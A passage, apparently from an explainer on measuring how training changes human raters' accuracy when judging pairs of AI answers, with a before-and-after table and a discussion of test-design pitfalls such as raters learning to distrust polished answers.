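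|---|---|---|
| Rater's accuracy | 78% | 84% |
| Agreement with researchers | 80% | 90% |
| Mistakes only the rater makes | 17 | 9 |
| Mistakes the rater and researchers share | 5 | 7 |

The rater's agreement with the researchers rises by ten points but her accuracy by only six, because she makes eight fewer mistakes of her own and repeats two more of theirs. Without known answers, the researchers could measure only the change in agreement.

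If the worse answer in a pair is obviously bad, untrained raters will score close to 100%, and training can do little to improve their scores. Pairs in which the worse answer is longer, more polished or more confidently worded better show whether a rater checks the content.

Raters can learn to distrust polish, just as Clark's workers learned to say "machine" more often, and their scores will then rise on a test in which the polished answer is always wrong. On 50 such pairs, a rater who always picked the polished answer before training and always picks the plain one afterward goes from 0% to 100% without checking any facts. Adding 50 pairs in which the polished answer is right would reveal this, because the same rater would score 50% both times.

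The results also apply only to the kind of judgment the pairs test. A rater who gets better at catching wrong numbers may be no better at choosing between two accurate replies to someone who is grieving. Ordinary preference data includes pairs in which both answers are wrong, and a rater who has practiced only on pairs with one good answer may not be ready to decide which error is worse.
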